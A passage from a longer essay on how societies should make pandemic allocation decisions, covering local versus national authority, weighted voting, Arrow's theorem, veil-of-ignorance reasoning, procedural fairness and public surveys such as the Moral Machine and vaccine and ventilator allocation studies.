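Smaller groups often know their own circumstances better than a distant government does, and they may want different things. *From Diversity to Coordination*, an article on European Covid-19 policy, points out that communities value health differently and that restrictions burden them differently, so local rules can fit their wishes more closely. The Netherlands and Sweden had laxer rules than the rest of the European Union when the article appeared, and it attributes this to a lower aversion to risk. Different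 policies also let countries learn from one another. But a Dutch resident who travels freely to Belgium exposes Belgians to the results of the Dutch policy.

Differences in local conditions are a weaker reason for local power than differences in what local people want, because a national government can write one rule that responds to conditions in each place. Simulations in *Local lockdowns outperform global lockdown* support this. Late in an epidemic, closing each county when its own infections reached the same set level worked better than a single lockdown for everyone. The advantage shrank when counties chose different levels. Those that reopened too early infected their neighbors, which then had to close again, so infections and days of closure both rose.

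Groups are also tied together because they share hospital beds and pay for them together. In the invented town, younger patients might fill the intensive care beds, and an old woman who had avoided infection could die of a heart attack because there was no room. Battisti and Mannelli (2025) argue in *Who decides who goes first?* that a national health system that promises care to everyone gives every patient an equal claim at the start. Any departure from equality then needs reasons that everyone could accept, and it must at least treat like cases alike. If one town's hospital tries to save the most lives and the next town's tries to save the most life-years, two identical patients can be treated differently depending on where the ambulance takes them.

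That is a strong argument for common criteria but a weaker one for common outcomes. Even if two hospitals follow the same rule, one with plenty of beds can admit people whom a full one must refuse. Uniformity also doesn't make a rule good. A national rule that wrongly gives disabled patients less priority may treat like cases alike everywhere, but it spreads the mistake to hospitals that might have avoided it.

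### Having more at stake

Giving everyone one vote on everything can leave everyone dissatisfied. Angell and Huseby describe three people voting on three proposals. Each proposal matters enormously to a different person, who wants it, and very slightly to the other two, who don't. With equal votes, all three proposals fail by two to one, although each voter would have been better off if all three had passed. If people had more say where they had more at stake, all three would pass.

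Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality*, use this kind of reasoning to defend local government. If the whole nation voted on every local matter, everyone would have equal power, but nobody would have much control over their own life. They argue that equal votes show equal respect only when people have roughly equal stakes.

But the argument supports a separate decision only when the effects stay inside the group. On issues with worldwide consequences, Brighouse and Fleurbaey think it calls for some kind of world government. In the town, their principle would keep everyone in one electorate but change the weight of each vote. If each death is valued at 3 million euros, the old have 890 million euros at stake and the young have 124 million, so closure would win.

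Outside the invented town, measuring stakes in money would favor the rich, as it would have favored the landowners at Birds Point. Brighouse and Fleurbaey instead measure stakes by how much a decision affects people's ability to flourish. Angell and Huseby add that losing a large sum may matter less to a billionaire than losing a traditional way of life does to a poor community. They also think gaining control over one's life matters more for people who have little of it.

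### Protecting a minority

Older people in the invented town will lose every ordinary vote on the epidemic. Letting them decide for themselves would not remove the danger, which comes from outside their group, even though being outvoted looks like the best reason for self-government. They need either more weight in the common decision or a limit on what the majority may do to them.

Rights provide such a limit. Brighouse and Fleurbaey see them as an extension of the same idea about stakes. A person's thoughts, movements and bodily integrity are mainly that person's concern, so other people should have no vote on them. A majority that ordered old people to stay indoors for years, while bearing no burden itself, would be deciding something in which it had little stake. But once moving around can infect others, the younger residents cannot claim, on this account, that going out is entirely their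 own business.

Rights are still needed under weighted voting. If closure cost each younger person 12,000 euros, the younger side would outvote the old even if each death counted as 3 million euros, and 300 people would die to spare the others a serious but bearable loss. Angell and Huseby hold that people's equal moral worth forbids sacrificing the vital interests of some for the benefit of others, "barring extreme cases." An epidemic may be such a case, so it is unclear how far their principle applies. Rights can also conflict, since the young have a claim to earn a living and the old have a claim to safety. But rights can keep some options off the ballot whoever is voting, such as denying old people hospital treatment altogether.

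### What Arrow's theorem rules out

When the town has three options instead of the two considered so far, it can become impossible to determine what the majority wants. Suppose a third of the voters rank full closure first, shielding the old second and staying open last. Another third rank shielding first, staying open second and full closure last. The remaining third rank staying open first, but they think any closure should apply to everyone, so they put full closure second and shielding last. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer full closure to shielding, two-thirds prefer shielding to staying open, and two-thirds prefer staying open to full closure. Whichever option the town adopts, two-thirds of the voters would rather have one of the others. This is the Condorcet paradox, named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician.

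In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem extends beyond majority voting. He showed that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options into one group ranking can meet all of the following conditions. The rule must work whatever rankings people have, and it must give a consistent order without cycles. If everyone prefers one option to another, the group must too. The group's order of any two options must depend only on how people rank those two. Finally, no single person's preferences may always prevail.

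The theorem rules out the idea that people's rankings always contain a single will of society which the right voting system would reveal. Voting can still be worthwhile. The theorem does not apply to a choice between two options, so it cannot explain the town's first mistake, and in practice people often agree enough to avoid cycles. It applies to any group of two or more, so it is no reason to favor subgroups over society as a whole.

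The theorem concerns rankings, which record the order of people's preferences but not how much is at stake for each person. Brighouse and Fleurbaey show that comparing stakes between people removes the problem. In a choice between options *x* and *y*, each person votes for the option that is better for him or her, and the vote has the weight |*f*(*I*(*x*)) − *f*(*I*(*y*))|. Here *I*(*x*) is how well the person's interests do under *x*, and *f* is a function that makes a given gain count for more if the person is badly off. An option wins if its supporters' adjusted gains add up to more than its opponents' adjusted losses, which is the same as having the higher total of *f*(*I*) across everyone. Because the option with the higher total always wins, the results cannot form a cycle in which *x* beats *y*, *y* beats *z* and *z* beats *x*.

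Anyone who knew everyone's interests could add them up without a vote. Brighouse and Fleurbaey reply that officials often have a rough idea of how much people have at stake without knowing which side they are on. But the proof also assumes that people vote according to their interests. And the weighted vote avoids the paradox only because someone has already chosen *f* and a scale for comparing stakes.

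### Choosing without knowing who you are

People in a large electorate can be just as selfish as people in a small one, so an argument for impartiality needs more than a wider vote. Philosophers have often used the veil of ignorance, which means choosing a rule as if you did not know which of the affected people you would be. Choosing this way, a younger voter in the town could no longer vote to stay open because they are young.

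The economist John Harsanyi proposed that people behind the veil should assume an equal chance of being anyone. A rational person would then choose whatever gives the best result on average. In the town that person has a one-in-five chance of being old. Closure reduces his or her risk of dying by 0.312 percentage points, which is worth 9,360 euros at 3 million per death, and the expected cost is 1,700 euros. So Harsanyi's chooser closes the town. If the town counts life-years and the old have only five left, the benefit falls to 1,485 euros and the same chooser keeps it open. (These sums treat a euro as equally valuable to everyone. Harsanyi's theory uses well-being, so a loss that ruins a poor family would count for more.)

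John Rawls, the American philosopher who made the veil famous in 1971, used a thicker one. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position*, his parties choose the principles of justice for a democratic society without knowing their personal characteristics or even their own ideas of a good life. They also do not know the odds of being in any particular position. For much of his career, Rawls thought they should then follow the maximin rule, which means choosing the option with the best worst outcome. According to Gaus (2015), Rawls later moved from this rule toward a less strict idea of what it is reasonable to choose.

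Rawls meant his argument for the basic principles of a society, so applying it to one closure is a stretch, but the town shows why the two versions can lead to different decisions. If the old are the worst-off group, a maximin rule for groups recommends closure even when they have five years left. It would still do so if closure cost each younger person 20,000 euros, as long as this did not leave the young worse off than the old. In *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, Harsanyi (1975) objected that maximin leads to absurd decisions, and ignoring any loss to four-fifths of the town looks like one. The rule also depends on who counts as worst off. Someone who dies at 25 has arguably lost more than anyone else. If we compare individual outcomes, maximin cannot choose between the policies, because an early death is possible under both.

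*The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* notes that much of the dispute is about whether Rawls has a good reason to keep his parties from knowing the odds. In the town the proportions are known, so it seems strange to ignore them. A follower of Rawls could answer that the parties are choosing for many generations and cannot know the proportions in each. That would be a better reason for caution about lasting institutions than about a closure of a few months.

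Both versions favor looking at society as a whole, but they don't settle who belongs behind the veil. A town could be impartial among its own residents while disregarding the neighboring villages. Both versions also largely set aside people's actual values. Rawls's parties do not know their own values, and Harsanyi's chooser needs a common scale of well-being that someone else must supply. Experimenters have since tried to put real people in a similar position, but the argument does not depend on what most people would choose.

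### A value that each person sets

The British philosopher John Harris took nearly the opposite approach. He held that only the person living a life can decide what it is worth. Holm (2024), in *The Contested Value of Life*, traces his reasoning to a choice between two patients who need the same treatment. Neither knows when he or she will die, so each stands to lose "the rest of our lives," which has no definite length. On this view, if both want to go on living, leaving either to die would be an equal injustice, regardless of age, health, family or usefulness to society. When we cannot save everyone, we should save as many people as we can.

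Harris therefore rejected quality-adjusted life-years. They count against disabled people twice, first because of the disability and then because saving a disabled person produces a smaller score. He complained that they help health economists "find more efficient ways of doing the wrong thing." He once accepted that someone who had not yet had a reasonable span of life could take priority over an otherwise similar patient who had, but later gave up that exception.

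Under this view, the invented town must not value preventing an old person's death less than preventing a young person's, so the last two rows of the table no longer apply. But equal value is not enough to decide whether to close. Closure costs 170 million euros and averts 312 deaths, so it is worthwhile only if averting a death is worth more than about 545,000 euros. Holm argues more generally that Harris's argument may show that lives have equal value to the people living them, but not how large that value is compared with other things. The value cannot be infinite, because saving two people would then be no better than saving one. If it is finite, enough other important benefits can outweigh it.

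Harris argued that a society should spend far more on saving lives, and that only an unforeseen disaster could make it impossible to save everyone in immediate danger. Holm replied that no existing society could do this, least of all a poor one. Children have a strong claim to an education, for instance, even if the money could save a few more patients.

Holm raises another difficulty about counting. During the 1952 polio epidemic in Copenhagen, people ventilated patients by hand, in shifts. Each person who took over saved the patient's life again, so one patient could account for several rescues a day. Measuring how much longer the patient lives would avoid the problem, but Harris cannot do that if the length of a life does not affect its value.

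Harris seems right that nobody else is entitled to tell an old woman that her remaining years matter less to her than a young man's matter to him. But it doesn't follow that she alone can decide how much the town should give up to protect those years. Holm concludes that each person determines the value of his or her own life, that all lives are equal in that respect, and that a society may still sometimes trade lives against other important goods.

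### Deciding in a hurry

All of this takes time, and delay in an epidemic leads to more deaths. If infections grow by 7 percent a day, as in Lampert's model, they double about every ten days, so a town that debated for a month would begin its closure with about eight times as many infections. The natural response is to hand the decision to people with the relevant training, and doctors have long claimed the authority to make it.

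Battisti and Mannelli agree that doctors must apply the rules to patients, because only doctors know the details of each case. But a doctor who also chooses the rules, alone at the bedside, may rely on private values or passing emotions, and two doctors may treat similar patients differently. A team of doctors can agree on criteria and publish them, as the Italian society of intensive care specialists did during the first wave of Covid-19. But medical training does not qualify anyone to justify the moral, legal and economic parts of the choice. Adding ethicists, lawyers and economists helps with the reasoning, but it does not give the team authority to choose among values on which reasonable citizens disagree.

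Battisti and Mannelli would give the final word to politicians, advised by experts who have no vote. Parliaments already make value judgments when they decide how much to spend on hospitals and how much on schools. Some object that politicians lack the knowledge to decide, but Battisti and Mannelli argue that anyone can understand a choice between favoring younger patients, favoring older ones and holding a lottery. In response to fears of cruel or discriminatory rules, they argue that the law, the evidence and the need for a coherent justification limit what politicians may adopt.

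This argument seems right about expertise but too confident about elections. The proposed panel would have perhaps three politicians from the majority and two from the opposition. If the parties in the invented town divided by age, this panel would vote three to two to stay open, leaving the old unprotected even though they had been heard.

Facts and values are also harder to separate in an emergency. Early in an epidemic nobody knows the risks well, and an expert who recommends waiting for better data has decided how much danger people should accept in the meantime. The Dutch and the Belgians could have reached different conclusions from the same studies. Elected representatives who delegate factual questions to experts should therefore also tell them how cautious to be, or the experts will decide that as well.

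A society can settle many of these questions before an emergency. In a quiet year, the town could decide whether to count deaths or life-years, how much cost is too much, and who may order a closure. When an epidemic came, epidemiologists would estimate the risks and an official would apply the rule. People who choose early also know less about whom the rule will hurt. Some of today's younger voters will be old when it is applied, and the next disease may be most dangerous to the young, as the 1918 influenza was to many young adults. Deciding early therefore provides some of the impartiality of the veil of ignorance without asking anyone to imagine being somebody else.

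However, no rule will cover every case that doctors meet, and a rule can outlast the conditions that justified it, as the floodway plan did at Birds Point. So the emergency powers should expire unless representatives renew them, and a later review should examine the values as well as the forecasts. A review that checks only whether the epidemiologists predicted the right number of deaths would not consider whether deaths were the right thing for the town to count.

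### A fair process and its limits

If people cannot agree on the right rule, perhaps they can agree on a fair way to choose one. This is the idea behind accountability for reasonableness, a framework that the philosopher Norman Daniels and the physician James Sabin proposed in 1997 for limits on health care. The group that drafted the Western Cape's dialysis rules used it. Hutton Ferris and Kniess (2026), in *Should We Use Citizens' Assemblies to Make Health Policy?*, list its four conditions:

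- Publicity: the decision-makers publish the reasons for their decisions.
- Relevance: fair-minded people can recognize those reasons as relevant to the choice.
- Revision and appeals: people can challenge a decision, and the decision-makers can change it.
- Regulation: someone makes sure that the decision-makers meet the other three conditions.

A decision that meets them can be legitimate without being right. *From General Principles to Procedural Values* compares this to a fair trial, whose verdict people can accept as legitimate even if they think the jury got it wrong. Similarly, a patient who loses a place in intensive care may think the hospital should have counted lives saved instead of years of life saved, yet accept that the people who made the rule had the authority to make it and gave her an honest reason.

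The main objection is that a process cannot settle what the decision should be. Suppose the old people in the invented town have five years left to live. One committee publishes a rule based on deaths and closes the town, while another publishes a rule based on life-years and keeps it open. Both give reasons that many fair-minded people would consider relevant, and both hear appeals, but their decisions differ by 312 deaths and the four conditions cannot show which is right.

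A stricter test of relevance would narrow the options, but someone would have to decide who counts as fair-minded and which reasons are good enough, which would revive the disagreement about values. Battisti and Mannelli require only that reasons be logical, clear about their assumptions, impartial and consistent with the evidence. This minimum test would exclude the Seattle committee's preference for churchgoers but allow both of the rules above.

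Daniels could accept much of this. According to Hutton Ferris and Kniess, he turned to process because he thought theories of justice were too general to resolve such disputes. If several answers are equally just, only legitimacy is left to argue about. This reply is weaker if one answer is better and people merely disagree about which. A fair process may then produce a worse result than an unfair one, and people may die because of it.

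The conditions also provide little guidance on whose values to use. Under the framework, members of the public may take part, but a decision can be legitimate without them. *Public involvement in the priority setting activities* describes a program to manage waiting times for treatment in which expert panels tried to rely on evidence and other justifiable factors, but no members of the public took part. Nobody could tell whether the public would have considered the same reasons relevant or applied them in the same way.

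The appeals condition is the hardest to meet in a crisis. A patient who needs a ventilator tonight cannot wait for a hearing, so an appeal will usually help only later patients. This is another reason to publish the rules early, while people who might lose under them still have time to object.

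## What surveys and experiments find

Officials who want to know which reasons the public would accept can ask people to choose between patients or between policies, and look for patterns in the answers. Whom they ask and which choices they offer both affect the results, sometimes more than the differences between countries do.

### The Moral Machine

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018), the largest survey of this kind, was an online game in which a self-driving car's brakes failed and it had to kill one of two groups. Each group had one to five characters, who could include babies, doctors, homeless people and pets, and players clicked on the outcome they preferred. The game varied nine things at once, including how many characters would die, their age, sex, fitness and social status, and whether pedestrians were crossing legally. About 2.3 million people in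 233 countries and territories made 39.61 million decisions.

Players' strongest preferences were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favor law-abiding pedestrians, people of higher status, fit people and women. Each preference was measured as the difference between two groups' probabilities of being spared. For age the difference was 0.49, so players spared the younger group in roughly three out of four dilemmas between young and old. About 493,000 players answered questions about their age, education, sex, income, politics and religion, and none of these characteristics reversed any of the nine preferences.

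Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries with at least 100 players into three clusters by the similarity of their answers. The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster consists of Latin America, France and some places once under French rule. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster, where players also markedly preferred to spare women and fit people.

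In *Collective Reflective Equilibrium in Practice (CREP) and controversial novel technologies*, Savulescu, Gyngell and Kahane (2021) point out that Eastern players cared more about sparing the law-abiding than about sparing the young, and that Southern players cared about high status nearly as much as about youth. A programmer who wanted to follow the three strongest preferences would therefore have to choose between the three strongest worldwide and the three strongest locally. The survey can't settle that choice, because it depends on whose preferences should count, which is the boundary problem.

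The obvious weakness is that the players chose to take part, and most were young, educated men. Savulescu and colleagues think the size of the sample eases this worry, since thousands of people outside that group also took part and gave similar answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about a fifth of the players gave their personal details, and comparing men with women or old with young cannot correct for something that nearly all players shared, such as an interest in driverless cars. The smallest national samples had only about 100 people. Awad and colleagues themselves warned policymakers not to treat the data as the final word.

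Another criticism is that the game forced a choice. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat both groups equally, and most did so when the groups differed only in personal characteristics such as age or sex. In the game, a player who thought a car should ignore age still had to choose which group to save. The game also made every death certain, although a real car could only estimate who would die and might mistake a short adult for a child.

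A subtler problem is that the averages mix how many people hold a preference with how consistently they act on it. Suppose 40 players in 100 always spare the younger group, and the other 60 spare the older group in six dilemmas out of ten. The average difference is 0.4 × 1 + 0.6 × (0.4 − 0.6) = 0.28 in favor of the young, although most players lean toward the old. The average and the majority can differ in this way only when the average is below 0.5, so the problem is minor for age but serious for weaker preferences, such as sparing people of high status.

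Finally, people may not want to live by the rule they recommend. Savulescu and colleagues describe an earlier survey by members of the same team, with about 2,000 responses, in which 76 percent preferred that cars save the most lives. But when respondents rated their willingness to buy a car on a scale from 1 to 100, they gave 50 to a car that would protect them and their families and 19 to one that might sacrifice them.

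### Vaccines and ventilators

During the pandemic, researchers could ask people about a real shortage. In *Citizens from 13 countries share similar preferences for COVID-19 vaccine allocation priorities*, Duch, Roope and colleagues (2021) showed each of 15,536 adults eight pairs of imaginary people and asked which person in each pair should get the vaccine first. The imaginary people varied at random in occupation, age, income, risk of dying from Covid-19, and risk of catching and passing on the virus.

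Respondents were about 20 percentage points more likely to select a candidate for vaccination if the candidate was a key worker rather than someone without a job. A high risk of death or of transmission added about 15 points, and being over 65 rather than under 26 added about 10. Respondents gave similar answers regardless of income, education or political views. Answers were also similar across countries, except in China, where respondents preferred to vaccinate younger adults. Duch and colleagues suggest that the Chinese sample was too young or that people were wary of giving a new vaccine to the elderly.

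Governments agreed with one another less than respondents did. In December 2020 nearly all planned to give priority to health workers and the clinically vulnerable, but Britain then prioritized people mainly by age, while an expert committee in France recommended vaccinating shop, school and transport workers. The survey supports broad priority for key workers more clearly than it supports either country's whole plan. Its samples were much more representative than the Moral Machine's, because the researchers set quotas to match the population in 11 of the 13 countries. But educated people were still overrepresented in most countries, and the Indian and Ugandan samples were mainly urban.

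Respondents in many countries also gave some priority to people on low incomes, whereas Moral Machine players had favored people of high status. The results probably differ because a low income in a pandemic suggests crowded housing and a job that cannot be done from home, while players of the car game could not infer need from status. If so, neither result shows a fixed view about rich and poor that officials could apply to a new problem.

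Duch and colleagues did not vary nationality, so their survey could not show whether people favor fellow citizens. Munzert, Ramirez-Ruiz and colleagues (2022) varied it in *Prioritization preferences for COVID-19 vaccination are consistent across five countries*. They found that people in Brazil, Germany, Italy, Poland and the United States agreed with experts about health workers and the sick but also put citizens ahead of non-citizens. *Building mass support for global pandemic recovery efforts in the United States* reports an American survey from April 2021 in which 67 percent wanted enough vaccine for people in the US even if people in developing countries had to wait longer.

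Unlike that question, the experiment in *How should COVID-19 vaccines be distributed between the Global North and South* made about 6,000 people in six European countries weigh nationality against medical risk. In all six, respondents favored the candidate at higher risk wherever that person lived. When everything else was equal, Germans favored their own residents, but Italian, French, Spanish and Swedish respondents favored someone from a low-income country. Italians therefore preferred citizens to non-citizens in one study, but foreigners in poor countries to their own residents in another. They may distinguish between a non-citizen living in Italy and a stranger in a poor country, or the different tasks may have produced the difference.

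*Pluralism and Allocation of Limited Resources* (Wilkinson, 2023) reviews the evidence on how people would allocate ventilators, including surveys by Wilkinson's own group. In Britain, a majority gave priority to patients who were more likely to survive, had longer to live, needed the machine for less time, or were younger or less frail. In his group's surveys, respondents could choose to toss a coin instead. About 20 percent did so when the patients were 15 years apart in age, and about 40 percent did in several scenarios where one patient was more disabled. These minorities would not have been visible without the coin option, and a rule that follows the majority would still override their preference.

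Wording changed the answers as well. When Buckwalter and Peterson (2020) asked Americans about general policies, support for saving the most lives fell if the policy would disadvantage people of color. When Wilkinson and colleagues asked Americans which of two patients should get the only ventilator, respondents overwhelmingly chose the one more likely to survive, regardless of race. People may believe in correcting injustice through policy but not when choosing between individual patients, or they may not have connected the two questions. A short online survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

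Wilkinson adds that the people most likely to suffer in a pandemic are often underrepresented in such surveys. The results also came too late for the first wave, when hospitals were writing their rules. Two of the earliest ventilator studies appeared as preprints in late June and early October 2020. Surveying people in advance would solve this only if their views stay the same in a crisis, and a little evidence suggests they mostly do. One study put moral dilemmas to about 130 older Americans in 2014 and to a second group in early 2020. The first group favored the greater overall benefit in about six scenarios out of eight, and the second in about five.

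### Trust in leaders

A government can lose the majority's trust even when it follows the majority's preference. Everett, Colombatto and Crockett (2021), with colleagues in 22 countries, tested how people react to leaders who take a position on a pandemic dilemma. The study ran in November and December 2020 with 23,929 participants, in samples that roughly matched each country's population by age and sex.

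Three of the study's five dilemmas involved harming or burdening some people for a greater overall benefit: whether to give younger patients priority for ventilators, whether to consider ending a lockdown, and whether to make tracing devices compulsory. The other two were about whether a country should keep protective equipment and medicines for its own citizens or send them where the need was greatest. Each participant read a leader's position and rated how trustworthy the leader was. In a separate task, participants voted for the person who would control a group's donation to charity and could secretly keep part of it.

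On both measures, people had less trust in leaders who accepted harm to some for the benefit of more, and more trust in those who treated everyone's welfare as equally important, including foreigners'. Utilitarianism, the view that the right choice is the one producing the most well-being overall, recommends both positions, so the public was not simply for or against it.

These results do not fit easily with the surveys in which most people would save the younger patient. One possible reason is that the alternative in the ventilator dilemma was equal access for everyone, which many surveys do not offer as an option. Another is that people want hard choices made but distrust anyone who seems comfortable making them. The preference for leaders who share supplies abroad is also hard to reconcile with the finding that 67 percent of Americans wanted their own country served first.

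Trust may depend less on which moral principle a leader follows than on whether the person judging the leader shares it. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (2023) revisited the earlier research on trust with varied dilemmas and found that people mainly trusted those whose judgments matched their own. If so, a leader facing a divided public would lose some people's trust whatever position they took. Research on trust can help officials predict how people will receive a decision, which is useful when they need people to stay home, but a popular decision can still be wrong.

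### Choosing within a limit

Most of these surveys asked for one choice at a time, so people could favor every good cause without noticing the combined downsides. Niek Mouter, Jose Ignacio Hernandez and Anatol Valentin Itten (2021), in *Public Participation in Crisis Policymaking*, used a method that prevents this. In spring 2020, about 30,000 Dutch people advised their government on which lockdown measures to relax. The eight options included letting nursing homes admit visitors, reopening hairdressers and other close-contact businesses, and lifting all restrictions in the northern provinces.

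Each option came with estimates of its effects, including extra deaths and added pressure on the health system. Participants chose a package of options whose total pressure on the health system could not exceed a set limit. Someone who wanted to reopen restaurants might have to give up family visits. Researchers varied the estimates between participants to infer from their packages how much weight people gave to each effect.

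Participants valued preventing 100 deaths among people under 70 as much as preventing 168 deaths among people over 70, so an older person's death counted for about 60 percent of a younger person's. In the invented town with the epidemic, counting lives gave both deaths equal weight, while counting life-years gave the death of an old person with eight years left 20 percent of the weight of a young person's. The Dutch average falls between the two. If the town's old residents were over 70 and it used the Dutch weight, closing would have a benefit of about 572 million euros (300 deaths × 1.786 million, plus 36 million for the young) and a cost of 170 million, so the town would close. Few participants may have held the average view, since the same average could result from some people counting lives and others counting years.

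Most participants wanted some relaxation, but not enough to badly overload hospitals. Many supported reopening close-contact businesses. They disliked lifting restrictions only for certain groups, such as people with immunity or residents of the north, because they thought a decision should unite the country. This bears on the choice between society and groups within it, and counts against letting regions set their own policies. But the evidence is weaker than the number of participants suggests, because they saw only one regional option.

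The 30,000 respondents came from two sources. About 3,000 belonged to a panel recruited to resemble the adult population, and about 26,000 volunteered through an open website. If officials had simply pooled the answers, nearly nine in ten would have come from volunteers. When opinion is evenly divided, a random sample of 3,000 has a margin of error of about 1.8 percentage points, and one of 26,000 has a margin of about 0.6. That small gain in precision matters little if volunteers differ from other people, as they usually do in education and strength of opinion.

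The open version let anyone contribute, and people may accept a decision more readily if they had that chance. So it makes sense to use the panel to estimate what the public thinks, and the open website to collect arguments and hear from people a panel might miss. Neither group chose the ceiling or the list of options. If the ceiling had been lower, or the options had included compensating restaurant owners, the same people might have given different advice.

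### Patients and everyone else

Quality-adjusted life-years need a score for each state of health, from 0 for a state as bad as death to 1 for full health. Researchers usually get this score by asking people how much of their life they would give up to avoid the state. Patients and healthy people give different answers. *Whose Quality of Life?* (Ubel, Loewenstein and Jepson, 2003) cites a study in which the general public scored life on dialysis at 0.39 and patients on dialysis scored it at 0.56. In another study, people without a colostomy, an opening in the abdomen that drains the bowel, scored life with one at 0.80, and patients who had one scored it at 0.92.

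This choice of respondents can reverse a decision. Suppose a health service can either keep one person alive on dialysis for ten years or prevent kidney failure in another person who would otherwise spend those ten years on dialysis.

| Whose scores | Ten years of life on dialysis | Preventing ten years on dialysis | Better use of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public (0.39) | 3.9 quality-adjusted years | 6.1 | Prevention |
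| Dialysis patients (0.56) | 5.6 | 4.4 | Treatment |

Using patients' scores therefore strengthens the case for saving people who are already ill, but weakens the case for curing or preventing the same illness. This can create a dilemma for advocates for disabled people, because arguing that life with a disability is good also appears to reduce the benefit of treating it.

The main argument for using patients' scores is that patients know what the condition is like. Savulescu and colleagues cite considerable evidence that most people, including doctors, are bad at predicting how they would feel if they became disabled, and that disabled people report high satisfaction with their lives. Healthy people asked to imagine dialysis tend to think about the needle and the machine and overlook the rest of the week, and they underestimate how far they would adapt.

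On the other side, the public pays for the health service, and everybody is a possible patient. A healthy person choosing what to insure against is partly behind a veil of ignorance, not knowing which illness will come. Adaptation can also hide a real loss. A patient who has given up hiking and work may have lowered his expectations, and his contentment is a poor reason not to restore what he lost. England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence uses scores from the general public, while Sweden's pharmaceutical benefits agency prefers scores from people who have the condition.

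Part of this disagreement is about facts, and better information could reduce it. Patients know best how their lives are going, but they have no special authority over how much a society should spend on improving those lives. Officials could therefore give the public an accurate account of patients' experience before asking it to set priorities.

### Choosing a patient from behind the veil

Self-interest can distort answers even when people have the facts. Karen Huang, Regan Bernhard and colleagues (2021), in *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, asked online participants about a hospital with one ventilator and two patients, one older and one younger. Participants chose between saving the younger patient, who could expect more years of life, and ignoring age, for example by treating whoever came first. Before choosing, some imagined having an equal chance of being either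 patient and decided what they would want for themselves.

Without this exercise, older participants opposed favoring the younger patient, while younger participants were more willing to. With it, support for saving the younger patient rose, and most older participants supported it too. The first experiment had 414 participants, and a second with 1,276 produced the same pattern. The researchers registered both in advance, which makes it less likely that they picked out a chance result.

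This is good evidence that older people's opposition was not simply a settled principle, but it doesn't prove that the new answer is fairer. Huang and colleagues removed one bias, but the method they chose, imagining an equal chance of being either patient, invites people to compare expected years of life, as Harsanyi's version of the veil does. Someone who thinks each patient has an equal claim to rescue, however long they will live, has no reason to change their mind after the exercise.

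In another small study, described by Savulescu and colleagues, people behind a veil gave more mixed answers. When choosing between two infants who would live for different lengths of time, they favored the longer life if the gap was large but mostly preferred to toss a coin if it was small, such as 40 years against 41. The same study asked 109 people whether to save one person or five, and only two tossed a coin.

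### Prejudice, and how to screen for it

Respondents in that study also always put non-disabled patients ahead of disabled ones, even if the disability was mild. In earlier experiments with runaway trolleys, many people favored compatriots over foreigners, and some discriminated by race or class. The Moral Machine did not include race, but if it had, the popularity of a preference for one's own group would not have made it acceptable. Majorities in the past held views about women and other races that almost nobody would now defend.

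The philosopher John Harris, who held that each person sets the value of his or her own life, called the Moral Machine "useless." He thought it outrageous to decide who dies by sampling people's preferences, because resolving a moral dilemma requires reasons. Savulescu and colleagues agree that preferences are not enough, but they don't think policymakers should consult moral theory alone. They argue that ignoring the public would risk replacing the tyranny of the majority with "the tyranny of the unusual few." Philosophers disagree about the right theory, and their theories rely on intuitions about cases, which vary with the wording of the question much as other people's do.

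Collective reflective equilibrium is a proposed method that adapts one of John Rawls's. In Rawls's version, one person adjusts their moral principles and their judgments about cases until the two fit together. In the collective version, the public supplies the judgments, and the aim is an acceptable policy rather than agreement on a theory.

Researchers first clean the data by discarding answers that change with the order or wording of the questions, checking that people understood the choice and had time to think, and making sure the sample represents the population. They also compare what people say with what they do. For example, Savulescu and colleagues cite surveys in which fewer than 45 percent of pregnant women said they would end a pregnancy after a diagnosis of Down syndrome, although more than 90 percent of those who receive the diagnosis do. But women who would continue the pregnancy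 anyway may be less likely to take the test, so the two groups may not be comparable.

Next, a panel compares the remaining preferences with the moral theories that philosophers take seriously. The panel drops any preference that conflicts with all or most reasonable theories, however popular it is. A preference that several theories support has a strong claim to shape policy. Savulescu and colleagues tried this on some of the preferences from the Moral Machine and the study with the infants. They used simplified versions of three theories: utilitarianism, contractualism (based on what people would choose behind a veil of ignorance), and a strict Kantian view (under which one person's rights can't be traded for another's benefit).

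| Public preference | Utilitarian | Contractualist | Strict Kantian | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save more people | Yes | Yes | No | Strong claim to shape policy |
| Save the younger | Yes | Yes, if the gap is large | No | Perhaps, for large gaps |
| Save women before men | No | No | No | Rejected |
| Save non-disabled people first | Depends on well-being | Perhaps, if the disability is very severe | No | Unsettled |

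A German government commission on automated driving took the position in the Kantian column in 2017, when it ruled that cars must not distinguish between people by age, sex, or physical or mental condition. That rule conflicts directly with the third-strongest preference in the Moral Machine.

Ordinary citizens take part in the screening first, through surveys and, where possible, citizens' juries. Their views then go to a smaller group of policymakers, ethicists, lawyers, medical and scientific experts and some lay members. Its members should be informed, impartial and able to sympathize with everyone involved, and they are meant to work with the public's intuitions instead of their own. Their recommendations still have to go through the ordinary democratic process.

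The procedure is good at removing preferences that nobody can defend, such as saving women first. It is less reliable when the theories disagree, because the result depends on which theories the panel includes and how it interprets them. Savulescu and colleagues say strict equality requires tossing a coin between saving one person and saving five. Wilkinson, who has often worked with Savulescu, thinks an egalitarian should save the five, since that gives each life equal weight. On his reading, all the theories in one row of the table agree, where the table shows one exception.

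The theories are also less independent than they look. If contractualism means choosing with an equal chance of being anyone, it will usually agree with utilitarianism, as Harsanyi intended. Savulescu and colleagues cite psychological evidence that people's choices behind the veil of ignorance often do match utilitarian ones. Counting the two theories separately then gives one way of thinking two votes out of three. Replacing one of them with a theory that gives priority to the worst off might lead to a different view about age or disability.

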